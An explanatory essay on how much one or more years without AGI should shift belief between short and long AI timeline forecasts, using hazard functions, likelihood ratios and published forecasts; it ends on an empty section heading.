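# How little a year without AGI shifts an AI timeline distribution

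## Timeline distributions, survival and hazard

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that a human can do. Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, and they disagree about the date by decades. Each year without AGI seems to support the later forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving within five years, and a second gives it an even chance within twenty-five. A year then passes without AGI. If both assume that the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives, the first put the chance of AGI that year at about 13%, and the second put it at about 3%. The first therefore gave a probability of 87% to what happened, and the second gave it 97%. The second forecast did slightly better, but both forecasters expected a year without AGI, so it is unclear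 how much the result can help settle their disagreement.

### Survival and hazard

Behind each of those dates stands a timeline distribution, the probabilities a forecaster gives to every possible arrival date of AGI, with "never" among them. Add up the probabilities of all the dates up to some time t and the total is the cumulative probability, F(t), the chance that AGI has arrived by then. A percentile runs the other way, from a probability to a date: the 25th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of having arrived, and the 50th percentile is the median. What is left over, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the survival probability, the chance that AGI has not arrived by time t. (The name comes from medical statistics, where the event that has not happened yet is usually a death.)

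The hazard of a given year is the chance that AGI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. Suppose a forecaster puts the hazard at 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 25% in the third. The survival probability, which is the chance of getting through all three years without AGI, is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the cumulative probability of AGI is 46%. Adding the three hazards would give 55%, which is too high because each hazard applies only to the cases in which AGI has not yet arrived. The second year's 20% applies to the 90% of cases left after the first year, so the probability at the outset that AGI arrives in the second year is 18%. The third year's 25% applies to the remaining 72%, which also gives 18%. AGI is therefore equally likely to arrive in either year, even though the hazard is higher in the third.

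Once the first year has passed without AGI, the forecaster removes its 10% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9 so that they add up to one again. The second year's probability rises from 18% to 20%, which equals its original hazard, because dividing by 0.9 reverses the multiplication by survival that gave the 18%.

Comparing two forecasts after the fact takes Bayes' rule, which is easiest to handle in odds. An observer who does not know which of two forecasts to trust starts with some odds between them. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecast gave to what she then observed, divided by the probability that the other gave it:

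new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A footnote in Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares two forecasting rules, one that gave a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and one that gave 25%. The ratio is 2, so an observer who sees no AGI by 2020 doubles her odds on the first rule: even odds become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3. She would also have doubled them if the rules had given 2% and 1%, because only the ratio matters. For a run of t years without AGI, the probability that each forecast gave to the outcome is its survival probability S(t), so the likelihood ratio is one forecast's S(t) divided by the other's.

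### Two forecasters and three shapes

The hypothetical short-timeline forecaster has a median five years away, and the hypothetical long-timeline forecaster has a median twenty-five years away. A median fixes only one point on a distribution, so many distributions share the same median. Three distribution shapes are enough here, and each corresponds to a different belief about AI.

The simplest distribution has a constant hazard, with S(t) = 2^(−t/m), where m is the median. The probability that AGI has not arrived halves every m years. In any year that begins without AGI, the short-timeline forecaster gives it a 12.9% chance of arriving and the long-timeline forecaster gives it 2.7%. This distribution suits someone who thinks that AGI depends on an insight that could come next year or in thirty years, and that nobody can tell from outside whether it is getting closer.

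People who forecast from trends tend to believe instead that the hazard rises over time. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a simple version. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster there, guesses that AI now makes software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the excess over ordinary speed doubles every five months. He also guesses that a twentyfold speed-up would mark an Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is on the way to AGI but some distance short of it. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If these guesses are right, the milestone is almost impossible next month, because the speed-up is still far below twentyfold, and the hazard rises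 as the speed-up gets closer to that level.

The waiting time is a number of doublings multiplied by the length of a doubling, and the forecaster is unsure of each by some factor, so the waiting time roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which its logarithm follows a bell curve. The survival function is then S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, m is the median waiting time and σ is the spread. For the short-timeline forecaster, σ is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of her probability between 2.2 and 11 years from now. For the long-timeline forecaster, σ is 0.9, which puts the same share between about 10 and 61 years. The hazard peaks at about 18% a year around years five and six for the short-timeline forecaster, and at about 3.5% around year twenty for the long-timeline forecaster, then slowly falls.

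The third shape is a hazard that falls from the start, S(t) = m/(m + t). The hazard in year n is 1/(m + n), so the short-timeline forecaster gives AGI one chance in six in the first year, one in seven in the second and one in eight in the third. This shape reflects doubt about how hard the problem is. If AGI might be fairly easy or extremely hard, each year without it is evidence that it is hard, so the forecaster lowers her chance for the following year.

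Davidson derives this family of curves from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success p, and treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). This is the third shape with m = 1. Applied to AI, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year that anyone tried. Davidson finds that implausibly high, and replaces Laplace's even spread with a distribution that gives a lower first-year chance. In the version he favours, a first-year chance of 1/X makes the chance of success within the first X years about 50%. The two invented forecasters have first-year chances of 1/6 and 1/26, well above the range of 1/1000 to 1/100 that Davidson prefers when counting from 1956 and setting aside any specific evidence about how close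 AGI is.

The hazard can also fall in a forecast that starts from a rising trend, because growth in computing power and human labour may slow. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this partly explains the long right-hand tail of its forecasts. Caution about the model can have a similar effect. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thought its August 2026 model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Those figures imply a hazard of roughly 24% a year until 2030 and roughly 13% a year over the following five years.

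The table gives the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year if it has not arrived before.

| Shape | Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | short-timeline | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Constant hazard | long-timeline | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Low, then rising | short-timeline | 2.2% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| Low, then rising | long-timeline | 0.02% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
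| Falling | short-timeline | 16.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Falling | long-timeline | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

The short-timeline forecaster's median is five years in all three of her rows, but her probability of AGI in the first year ranges from 2% to 17%. Someone who knows only her median therefore knows very little about how likely she thinks AGI is in the next year.

### What a published median dates

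"A five-year timeline" could mean the average, median or most likely waiting time. With the lognormal shape, these are 6.9, 5 and 2.6 years for the short-timeline forecaster. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short LessWrong post of April 2026, begins with the natural reading, the average, which is infinite or undefined if the forecaster gives any probability to "never". With the falling hazard, the average is infinite for both forecasters even without that possibility, because the tail is so heavy. The post suggests that most people probably mean the median, which is what forecasters usually use when they specify the measure.

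A forecast that gives some probability to "never" can have two medians. The unconditional median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The conditional median is the date by which AGI has arrived in half of the futures where it ever does, and it is always the earlier of the two. Suppose both invented forecasters gave "never" 20% and applied the constant-hazard curve to the other 80%. Their conditional medians would still be 5 and 25 years, but their unconditional medians would be about 7 and 35. If they gave "never" more than 50%, there would be no unconditional median.

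The best-known expert figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked a standing panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen and, assuming it does, a date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on forecasting questions, also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a date of 2047.

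So 2050 is a conditional median. Multiplying its 50% by 0.8 puts the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, halfway between the median and the upper quartile, or about 2057. This estimate is rough because it interpolates linearly between those two points and treats the panel's separate medians as one person's beliefs. Even so, switching from the conditional to the overall median moves the date seven years later with no change in the experts' views.

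Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does not split its question in this way. Its forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and put the rest after the end of the range. In early 2025 the community forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had 1.7% on dates after 2199. The median is unconditional, and in late October 2026 it was November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. According to the Longterm Wiki, a single system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities and score highly on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). A second Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", had a median of September 2027, but its criteria are much easier to meet. According to The Decoder, they include solving the maths section of the SAT from a picture and exploring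 all the rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is a narrower event than AGI. Their condition excludes futures with a large deliberate slowdown, just as "if AGI arrives" excludes futures without AGI, and both conditions make the forecast date earlier.

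Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend lines themselves, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark extrapolations predict.

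Company researchers also tend to expect AGI early. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years. His colleague Shane Legg gives a single probability, 65% by 2028, and no median, according to Inc. Russia.

Only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is real disagreement. The forecasters are predicting dates for different events under different conditions, and the expert panel answered half a year before the METR estimate came out. The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from an older dialogue, *AI Timelines*, held while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI. Three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question gave medians for the same event, the point at which AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely.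 Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra said 13 and Ege Erdil said 40.

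## What one year without AGI says about which forecaster is right

An onlooker who cannot choose between two forecasters could simply wait a year. Suppose AGI does not arrive. Each forecaster gave that outcome a probability of one minus her hazard for the year, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the long-timeline forecaster is

(1 − long hazard) / (1 − short hazard)

With constant hazards of 2.7% and 12.9%, this comes to 0.973/0.871, or 1.12. If the onlooker started at even odds, her odds are now 1.12 to 1, and her probability that the long-timeline forecaster is right has gone from 50% to 53%. Had she started at 20% she would now be at 22%, and from 80% she would have reached 82%. ("Right" has a narrow meaning here. The onlooker assumes that one of the two distributions is correct, when in reality both could be badly off.)

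The falling hazard produces a slightly larger ratio, 1.15, because the short-timeline forecaster then gives AGI a one-in-six chance of arriving in the first year. With the hazard that starts low and rises, she gives it only about a 2% chance, so the ratio is 1.02 and the onlooker ends the year at 50.6%.

### Why twenty years between medians count for so little

The ratio is only 1.12, even though the medians are twenty years apart, because both forecasters put little probability on AGI arriving in the first year. A large ratio would require the short-timeline forecaster to have thought a year without AGI unlikely, and she gave it 87%.

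A longer timeline would not widen the gap much either, since no probability exceeds 100%. Someone certain that AGI would never arrive would beat the short-timeline forecaster by a factor of 1/0.871, or about 1.15. A year without AGI therefore favours that person only slightly more than someone who expects AGI in twenty-five years.

With constant hazards, the ratio depends on the reciprocals of the two medians:

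likelihood ratio = 2^(1/short median − 1/long median)

The ratio depends mostly on how soon the short-timeline forecaster expects AGI. For medians of 5 and 25 years, the exponent is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, which gives a ratio of 1.12. Doubling the long median to 50 years raises the ratio only to 1.13, while halving the short median to 2.5 years raises it to 1.28.

A forecaster's median is a poor guide to how much a year without AGI reveals if her hazard is not constant. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the 25% is spread evenly over 2026 and 2027, his hazard is about 13% a year. The short-timeline forecaster has the same hazard, but her median is five years away and Alexander's is about eight.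 An onlooker comparing him with the long-timeline forecaster would therefore learn about as much from a 2027 without AGI as if his median were five years away.

### What happens if AGI does arrive

If AGI arrives during the year, the evidence is much stronger. The likelihood ratio is then the short-timeline forecaster's hazard divided by the other forecaster's. Under constant hazards, that is 12.9/2.7, or about 4.7 to 1 in her favor. The onlooker who started at even odds now gives her an 83% chance of being right.

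The falling hazard gives a similar figure, 4.3 to 1. The rising hazard gives about 127 to 1, because the long-timeline forecaster put the chance of AGI in the first year below one in 5,000. That chance comes from the far tail of a bell curve, where few people would trust their own model, so the exact ratio means little. But the ratio for arrival has no upper limit, because AGI would count more heavily against the long-timeline forecaster the closer her hazard is to zero.

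This asymmetry is fair to the short-timeline forecaster. She loses a little credibility nearly every year, but she would gain much more if AGI arrived. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the general rule from the probability axioms: a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. If she expects to be more confident next year on average, she should be more confident already. A high chance of weak evidence in one direction must therefore be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

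In the constant-hazard case, the undecided onlooker initially puts the chance of AGI that year at 7.8%, the average of the two hazards. If AGI doesn't arrive (a 92.2% chance), her confidence in the long-timeline forecaster rises by 2.8 percentage points. If it does arrive, her confidence falls by 32.6 points, to 17.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each about two and a half points, so her expected change in confidence is zero.

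So a rational person can know in advance which way she will probably revise her view. Many people find this suspicious. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky mocks people who update slowly in predictable directions and says a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. Lewis replies that only the average revision has to be zero. His main example is forecasting whether an event that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. On most days the forecaster lowers her probability slightly because less time is left, and on a rare day she raises it to nearly 100%.

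Lewis accepts that a forecaster who always updated too slowly would also produce a steady drift. One series of forecasts cannot show whether a drift has this cause. He recommends checking a long record across many questions to see whether the things a forecaster called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. No such record exists for AGI timelines, because the first arrival of AGI is a single event.

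The same asymmetry makes it easy to mistake a long-timeline forecaster's run of good years for skill. Even if the short-timeline forecaster's distribution is exactly correct, the long-timeline forecaster has an 87% chance of scoring better in the first year. Lewis gives a similar example with ten separate questions. A well-calibrated crowd gives each event a 90% chance, an overconfident forecaster gives each one 99%, and nine of the ten happen. The overconfident forecaster scores better on those nine questions but worse overall (0.196 against 0.180 on the Brier scale, where lower is better), because her penalty on the tenth is larger than her combined gains on the other nine.

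### How much information a year can be expected to give

The bit is the usual unit for comparing the small, likely update with the large, unlikely one. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 is zero bits, or no information, a ratio of 2 is one bit, and a ratio of 4 is two bits. Under constant hazards, a year without AGI gives 0.16 bits in favour of the long-timeline forecaster, and AGI arriving that year would give 2.24 bits in favour of the short-timeline forecaster.

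If the short-timeline forecaster is right, the onlooker has a 12.9% chance of gaining 2.24 bits in the correct direction and an 87.1% chance of being pushed 0.16 bits the wrong way. The average is 0.29 − 0.14, or 0.15 bits towards the truth. If the long-timeline forecaster is right, the same sum with her probabilities gives 0.156 − 0.061, or about 0.09 bits. (Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

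Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One toss gives, on average, about 0.13 bits of evidence about which it is if the coin is fair, and 0.12 bits if it is biased. Waiting a year to see whether AGI arrives gives about the same amount of evidence about which forecaster is right.

| Shape | Ratio for the long-timeline forecaster if no AGI | Onlooker moves from 50% to | Ratio for the short-timeline forecaster if AGI arrives | Expected bits if short is right | Expected bits if long is right |
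|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.12 | 52.8% | 4.7 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Low, then rising | 1.02 | 50.6% | about 127 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Falling | 1.15 | 53.6% | 4.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The information is uneven, which the averages don't show. With the rising hazard, the average of 0.12 bits comes from a 2% chance of a seven-bit surprise. In the other 98% of cases, the onlooker gets 0.03 bits of evidence favoring the wrong forecaster.

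These amounts are small compared with the disagreements between real forecasters. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra gives a 25% chance to a scenario that Kokotajlo considers 50% likely, and describes the difference as one bit of evidence that one of them sees and the other does not. If the scenario came true, that would be one bit of evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast over Cotra's, because he gave it twice the probability. But moving Cotra from 25% to 50% would take about 1.6 bits, because her odds would have to rise from 1:3 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 3.

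### Greenblatt and Anthropic

Real forecasters seldom give probabilities for the same event over the same period, but one disagreement comes close. In a blog post about policy recommendations it sent to the White House science office in March 2025, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is a higher bar than AGI. Later that year Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of such systems by early 2027 at about 6%.

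Greenblatt also tried to make the prediction testable. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do AI research and development with little or no human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027.

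Anthropic gave no percentage, so the figure used for it here is Greenblatt's interpretation of its statements, about 50%. He notes that "we expect" in the blog post sounds like more than 50%, while other company statements sound closer to 25%. The recommendations themselves said only that powerful AI "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

With Anthropic's forecast at 50% and Greenblatt's at 6%, the likelihood ratio if powerful AI does not arrive in time is 0.94/0.50, or 1.88, in Greenblatt's favor. An onlooker who started at even odds would then give Greenblatt's forecast a 65% chance of being the better one. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio is 1.25 and the chance rises only to 56%. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio is 0.50/0.06, or 8.3, in favor of Anthropic's 50% forecast, and the onlooker would give that forecast an 89% chance.

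Even a missed prediction from the company with the most aggressive official timeline would leave an onlooker far from certain which forecaster is right. Greenblatt also argues that this miss on its own should not change anyone's mind too much, because a well-calibrated forecaster is often wrong about things she gave 50%. His own 6% includes some deference to people with very short timelines. If he had said 0%, the likelihood ratio in his favour would have risen only from 1.88 to 2, and the arrival of powerful AI would have proved his forecast wrong outright.

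Those figures cover about eighteen months, so a one-year ratio needs some interpolation. Greenblatt estimates that anyone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance for early 2027 must have given it more than a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026, which was then about eleven months away. He does not give his own probability for that period, but it must lie between 0% and 6%. If we use 25% for Anthropic, the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.33. Someone who started at even odds and saw no powerful AI before October 2026 would be about 56% or 57% confident that Greenblatt was right.

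Greenblatt expected that progress in 2026 would probably move his forecast towards slightly later dates. He says in a footnote that this is consistent because it was balanced by some chance of a large move towards earlier dates. For example, he would raise his 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI systems were tripling the speed of research engineers and usually completing tasks that take weeks.

*AI Timelines* provides a second comparison. In late 2023, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. Kokotajlo and Erdil are exactly as far apart as Anthropic (on Greenblatt's reading) and Greenblatt, so if 2027 ends without AGI, the ratio between them is again 1.88. This time the ratio covers about four years, which works out to 1.17 a year assuming a constant hazard. For Cotra against Kokotajlo, it is 1.12 a year, the same as for the two invented forecasters.

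### When a single year is strong evidence

A year without AGI can count heavily against a forecaster who put most of her probability on that year. Suppose she gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving in 2027, and it does not. She gave that outcome a probability of 0.10, while the long-timeline forecaster's constant hazard gave it 0.973. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9.7, and an undecided onlooker's confidence in the long-timeline forecaster rises from 50% to 91%. If she had said 70%, the ratio would be 3.2 and the onlooker's confidence would rise to 76%.

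A year without AGI can double the odds against a forecaster only if she gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving that year. Even with the rising hazard, the short-timeline forecaster's probability peaks at about 18% a year, so no single year can multiply the odds against her by more than 1.22.

People do reach such high probabilities when they imagine particular developments happening first. Kokotajlo wrote a six-step scenario for the dialogue and asked how each step would change everyone's chance of AGI by 2027. In the fourth step, set in late 2025, AI assistants learn continuously from millions of customers, and reports suggest that they have roughly doubled the productivity of researchers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo said that he would then be at 90%, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%. If all that had happened and 2027 had still ended without AGI, the ratio in Erdil's favour over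 Kokotajlo would have been 0.70/0.10, or 7, instead of 1.88. (Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that he had not expected events to move quite so fast.)

Strong evidence against a precise date is still weak evidence about whether AGI is near. A colleague might agree with the 2027 forecaster about almost everything but expect one more year of engineering work, and so put her 90% on 2028. When 2027 ends without AGI, the first forecaster loses almost all her credibility, while her colleague loses very little.

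## How many years it takes to tell two forecasts apart

Several years without AGI are stronger evidence than one, because the yearly likelihood ratios multiply. With constant hazards, each year without AGI multiplies the odds in favour of the long-timeline forecaster by 1.117. The combined ratio is 1.74 after five years, 3.0 after ten and 9.2 after twenty.

With the other two shapes the ratio changes from year to year, but there is a shortcut. A forecaster's chance of getting through year n without AGI, if AGI has not arrived before, is S(n)/S(n − 1). Multiply these chances for year one, year two and so on up to year t, and every term cancels except S(t). The cumulative likelihood ratio is therefore

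S_long(t) / S_short(t)

With the rising hazard, for example, the short-timeline forecaster gave a 50% chance of five years passing without AGI, and the long-timeline forecaster gave a 96% chance. The ratio after five years is 1.93, regardless of how the hazard changed during those years.

### A limit that holds for every shape

S_long(t) is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the ratio cannot exceed 1/S_short(t). This limit depends only on the short-timeline forecaster. When her median passes without AGI, S_short is one half, so the ratio is at most 2. The limit rises to 10 at her 90th percentile and 20 at her 95th. The ratio reaches the limit only if the other forecaster gave AGI no chance of arriving in that period.

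Readers can use a forecaster's published percentiles to work out how many years without AGI would count heavily against her forecast. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is 2027, his median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. Ord calculates that this implies a 28% chance of such an AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still.

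Kokotajlo gives a 72% probability that no such AI will exist by January 2029. Nobody can give that outcome more than 1/0.72, or 1.39, times the probability he does, not even someone who thinks that AI of this kind is impossible. If there is still no such AI, the limit rises to 2.7 in January 2033 and 4.2 in January 2037. It doesn't reach 10 until after 2050.

The ratio is lower against a real rival forecast. Ord's median is 2038 for an AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If we treat this as the same event Kokotajlo forecasts, Ord gives slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching January 2037 without it and Kokotajlo gives 24%, so the ratio is a little over 2. Someone who gave the two forecasts equal odds in 2026 would have to wait almost eleven years without the event to become about 68% confident in Ord's.

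Telling two forecasts of superintelligence apart can take more than a century. A commenter on Ord's post quotes Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for its arrival as 2027 and 2195. Even if superintelligence never arrives, the evidence would not favor a forecast of "never" over Kokotajlo's by 10 to 1 until 2195.

A forecaster can also lower the limit by being cautious about her own model. The model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Brendan Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. If there is no Automated Coder by either date, the limit against the model would be 3.3 at the first date and almost 10 at the second, compared with 2.5 and 5 against Halstead's forecast.

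The same limit makes it unlikely that the onlooker will be badly misled. The ratio can reach 10 to 1 only once S_short has fallen to 10% or less. So if the short-timeline forecaster's distribution is correct, there is at most a 10% chance that AGI takes long enough to arrive for the ratio to reach 10 to 1 against her.

### The waits for the two forecasters

Under constant hazards, the ratio after t years is 2^(t/m_short − t/m_long), where m_short and m_long are the two medians. Setting this equal to a target ratio K and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the wait:

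t = log2(K) / (1/m_short − 1/m_long)

For medians of 5 and 25 years, the denominator is 0.16. Reaching 3 to 1 takes 1.58/0.16, or about 10 years, and reaching 10 to 1 takes 3.32/0.16, or about 21 years. An onlooker who began at even odds would be 75% confident in the long-timeline forecaster at 3 to 1 and 91% at 10 to 1.

The table shows how many years without AGI each ratio requires. The last column shows when the short-timeline forecaster's 90th percentile passes, which is the earliest any rival could reach 10 to 1.

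| Shape | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 | Her 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6 | 10 | 21 | 17 |
| Low, then rising | 5 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 14 |
| Falling | 8 | 25 | never | 45 |

The rising hazard gives the weakest evidence in the first year, a ratio of only 1.02, but it reaches 10 to 1 soonest. By the fifth year the short-timeline forecaster puts the hazard at 18% and the long-timeline forecaster puts it below 2%, so that year alone multiplies the odds by 1.2. Someone who stopped watching after two years without AGI, having learned little from them, would miss the more informative years that come next.

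The number of years between two medians is a poor guide to the wait, as the medians of 4, 13 and 40 years in *AI Timelines* show. Kokotajlo and Cotra were nine years apart, and about nine years without AGI would favour Cotra by 3 to 1. Cotra and Erdil were 27 years apart, but favouring Erdil over Cotra by 3 to 1 would take about 30 years, and 10 to 1 would take 64. (These are rough figures, because none of the three believed in a constant hazard.)

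AGI may well arrive before any of these waits is over. Even if the long-timeline forecaster is right, with constant hazards there is a 24% chance that AGI arrives before the evidence favours her by 3 to 1, and a 44% chance that it arrives before the evidence favours her by 10 to 1. The onlooker then has to weigh the years without AGI against the arrival itself, which favours the short-timeline forecaster by 4.7 to 1. If AGI arrives in year 5, the combined evidence favours the short-timeline forecaster by about 3 to 1. If it arrives in year 15, the two effects cancel, and if it arrives in year 25, the evidence favours the long-timeline forecaster by about 3 to 1.

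### Why the evidence can stop accumulating

With the falling hazard, the cumulative ratio is 5(5 + t)/(25 + t). It reaches 3 after 25 years and 4 after 75, and it approaches 5 but never reaches it. If the onlooker began at even odds, she can therefore never become more than 83% confident in the long-timeline forecaster.

The ceiling exists because the two forecasters come to expect nearly the same thing. Their hazards start at 16.7% and 3.8%, but by year 76, if AGI has still not arrived, they are 1.2% and 1.0%, and another year without AGI hardly favours either forecaster. (The short-timeline forecaster's curve is that of someone who learns the hazard from waiting, as in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy.)

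She had also allowed from the start for a very long wait, in case AGI proved hard. She gave 6.25% to 75 years without AGI, and the long-timeline forecaster gave it 25%, so even that long a wait would favor the long-timeline forecast by only 4 to 1. For distributions of this shape, the ratio is capped at the long median divided by the short one, so medians of 5 and 10 years could never produce a ratio above 2.

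A falling hazard is not the only cause of a ceiling. Suppose again that both forecasters give "never" 20% and apply the constant-hazard curve to the other 80%. S_short can then never fall below 20%, so no rival could be ahead by more than 5 to 1. Against this particular rival the result is worse still:

ratio = (0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−t/25)) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−t/5))

The ratio peaks at about 2.7, short of 3 to 1, after 23 or 24 years, then declines to 2.0 after 50 years and 1.25 after a century. By the time it peaks, nearly all the dates the short-timeline forecaster thought likely have passed, and most of her remaining probability is on "never". The long-timeline forecaster still gives probability to many later dates, so further years without AGI begin to count more against her forecast than against the short-timeline one.

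If we add a 20% chance of "never", the evidence no longer reaches 3 to 1 after ten years, or at any later time. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also left 20% for the possibility that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

Forecasts built from trends can have a similar tail, and the part of a forecast furthest in the future takes the longest to test. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the date of an Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that the forecasters might become less confident if the milestone began to look further away, because their uncertainty would spread over more years.

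### Fifty-six years of coin tosses

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) gave a simple model of researchers' long failure to produce AGI. Each year, the toss of a weighted coin determines whether AI arrives, and nobody knows the weighting at the start. They counted 56 tosses without AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field of AI began.

If the coin produced AI in 90% of years, the chance of 56 failures in a row would be 10^−56. At 10% of years it would be 0.9^56, or about 0.3%, and at 1% it would be about 57%. The record therefore favours the 1% coin over the 10% coin by about 200 to 1.

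Fifty-six years without AI barely help to distinguish between forecasts that put the annual chance of AI at 1% or less. A coin that produces AI in 1% of years has a 57% chance of failing 56 times in a row, and a coin that produces it in 0.0001% of years is practically certain to do so. The failures therefore shift the odds toward the second coin by a factor of only 1.76, even though the first takes a century on average and the second takes a million years. The shift is this small because of the percentile limit. The 1% coin has a median of 69 years, so after 56 years the evidence could not yet favor any rival over it by 2 to 1.

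The early failures needn't count against the short-timeline forecaster, even though her constant hazard of 12.9% is higher than the 10% that the record strongly disfavours. She claims only that the hazard is 12.9% now. She can agree that it was close to zero in 1956, when computers were far too weak, and she would then have predicted those failures.

How many failures count against her therefore depends on when her hazard began to apply. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an explanation of Davidson's model, uses the term "regime start-time" for the date before which a failure to build AGI carries no useful information about later attempts. Starting in 1956 gives 65 failed years by 2021. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, so someone could instead start in 2017. Nine failures have a 39% chance under the 10% coin and a 91% chance under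 the 1% coin, so moving the start date has reduced the ratio between the two chances from 200 to 2.4.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects to assuming a constant yearly chance of success over any long period, using electric lighting as an example. Edison's trials were brief and came near the end of a much longer effort. Nearly a century passed between the first research prototype of an incandescent light and the mass production of a longer-lasting bulb. A single yearly success rate would have been far too high for the early decades and far too low for the last few years. The criticism seems right, and it also applies to the two invented forecasters. Their constant hazards are reasonable only while they expect the state of the field to stay roughly the same.

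### Have failed predictions already refuted short timelines?

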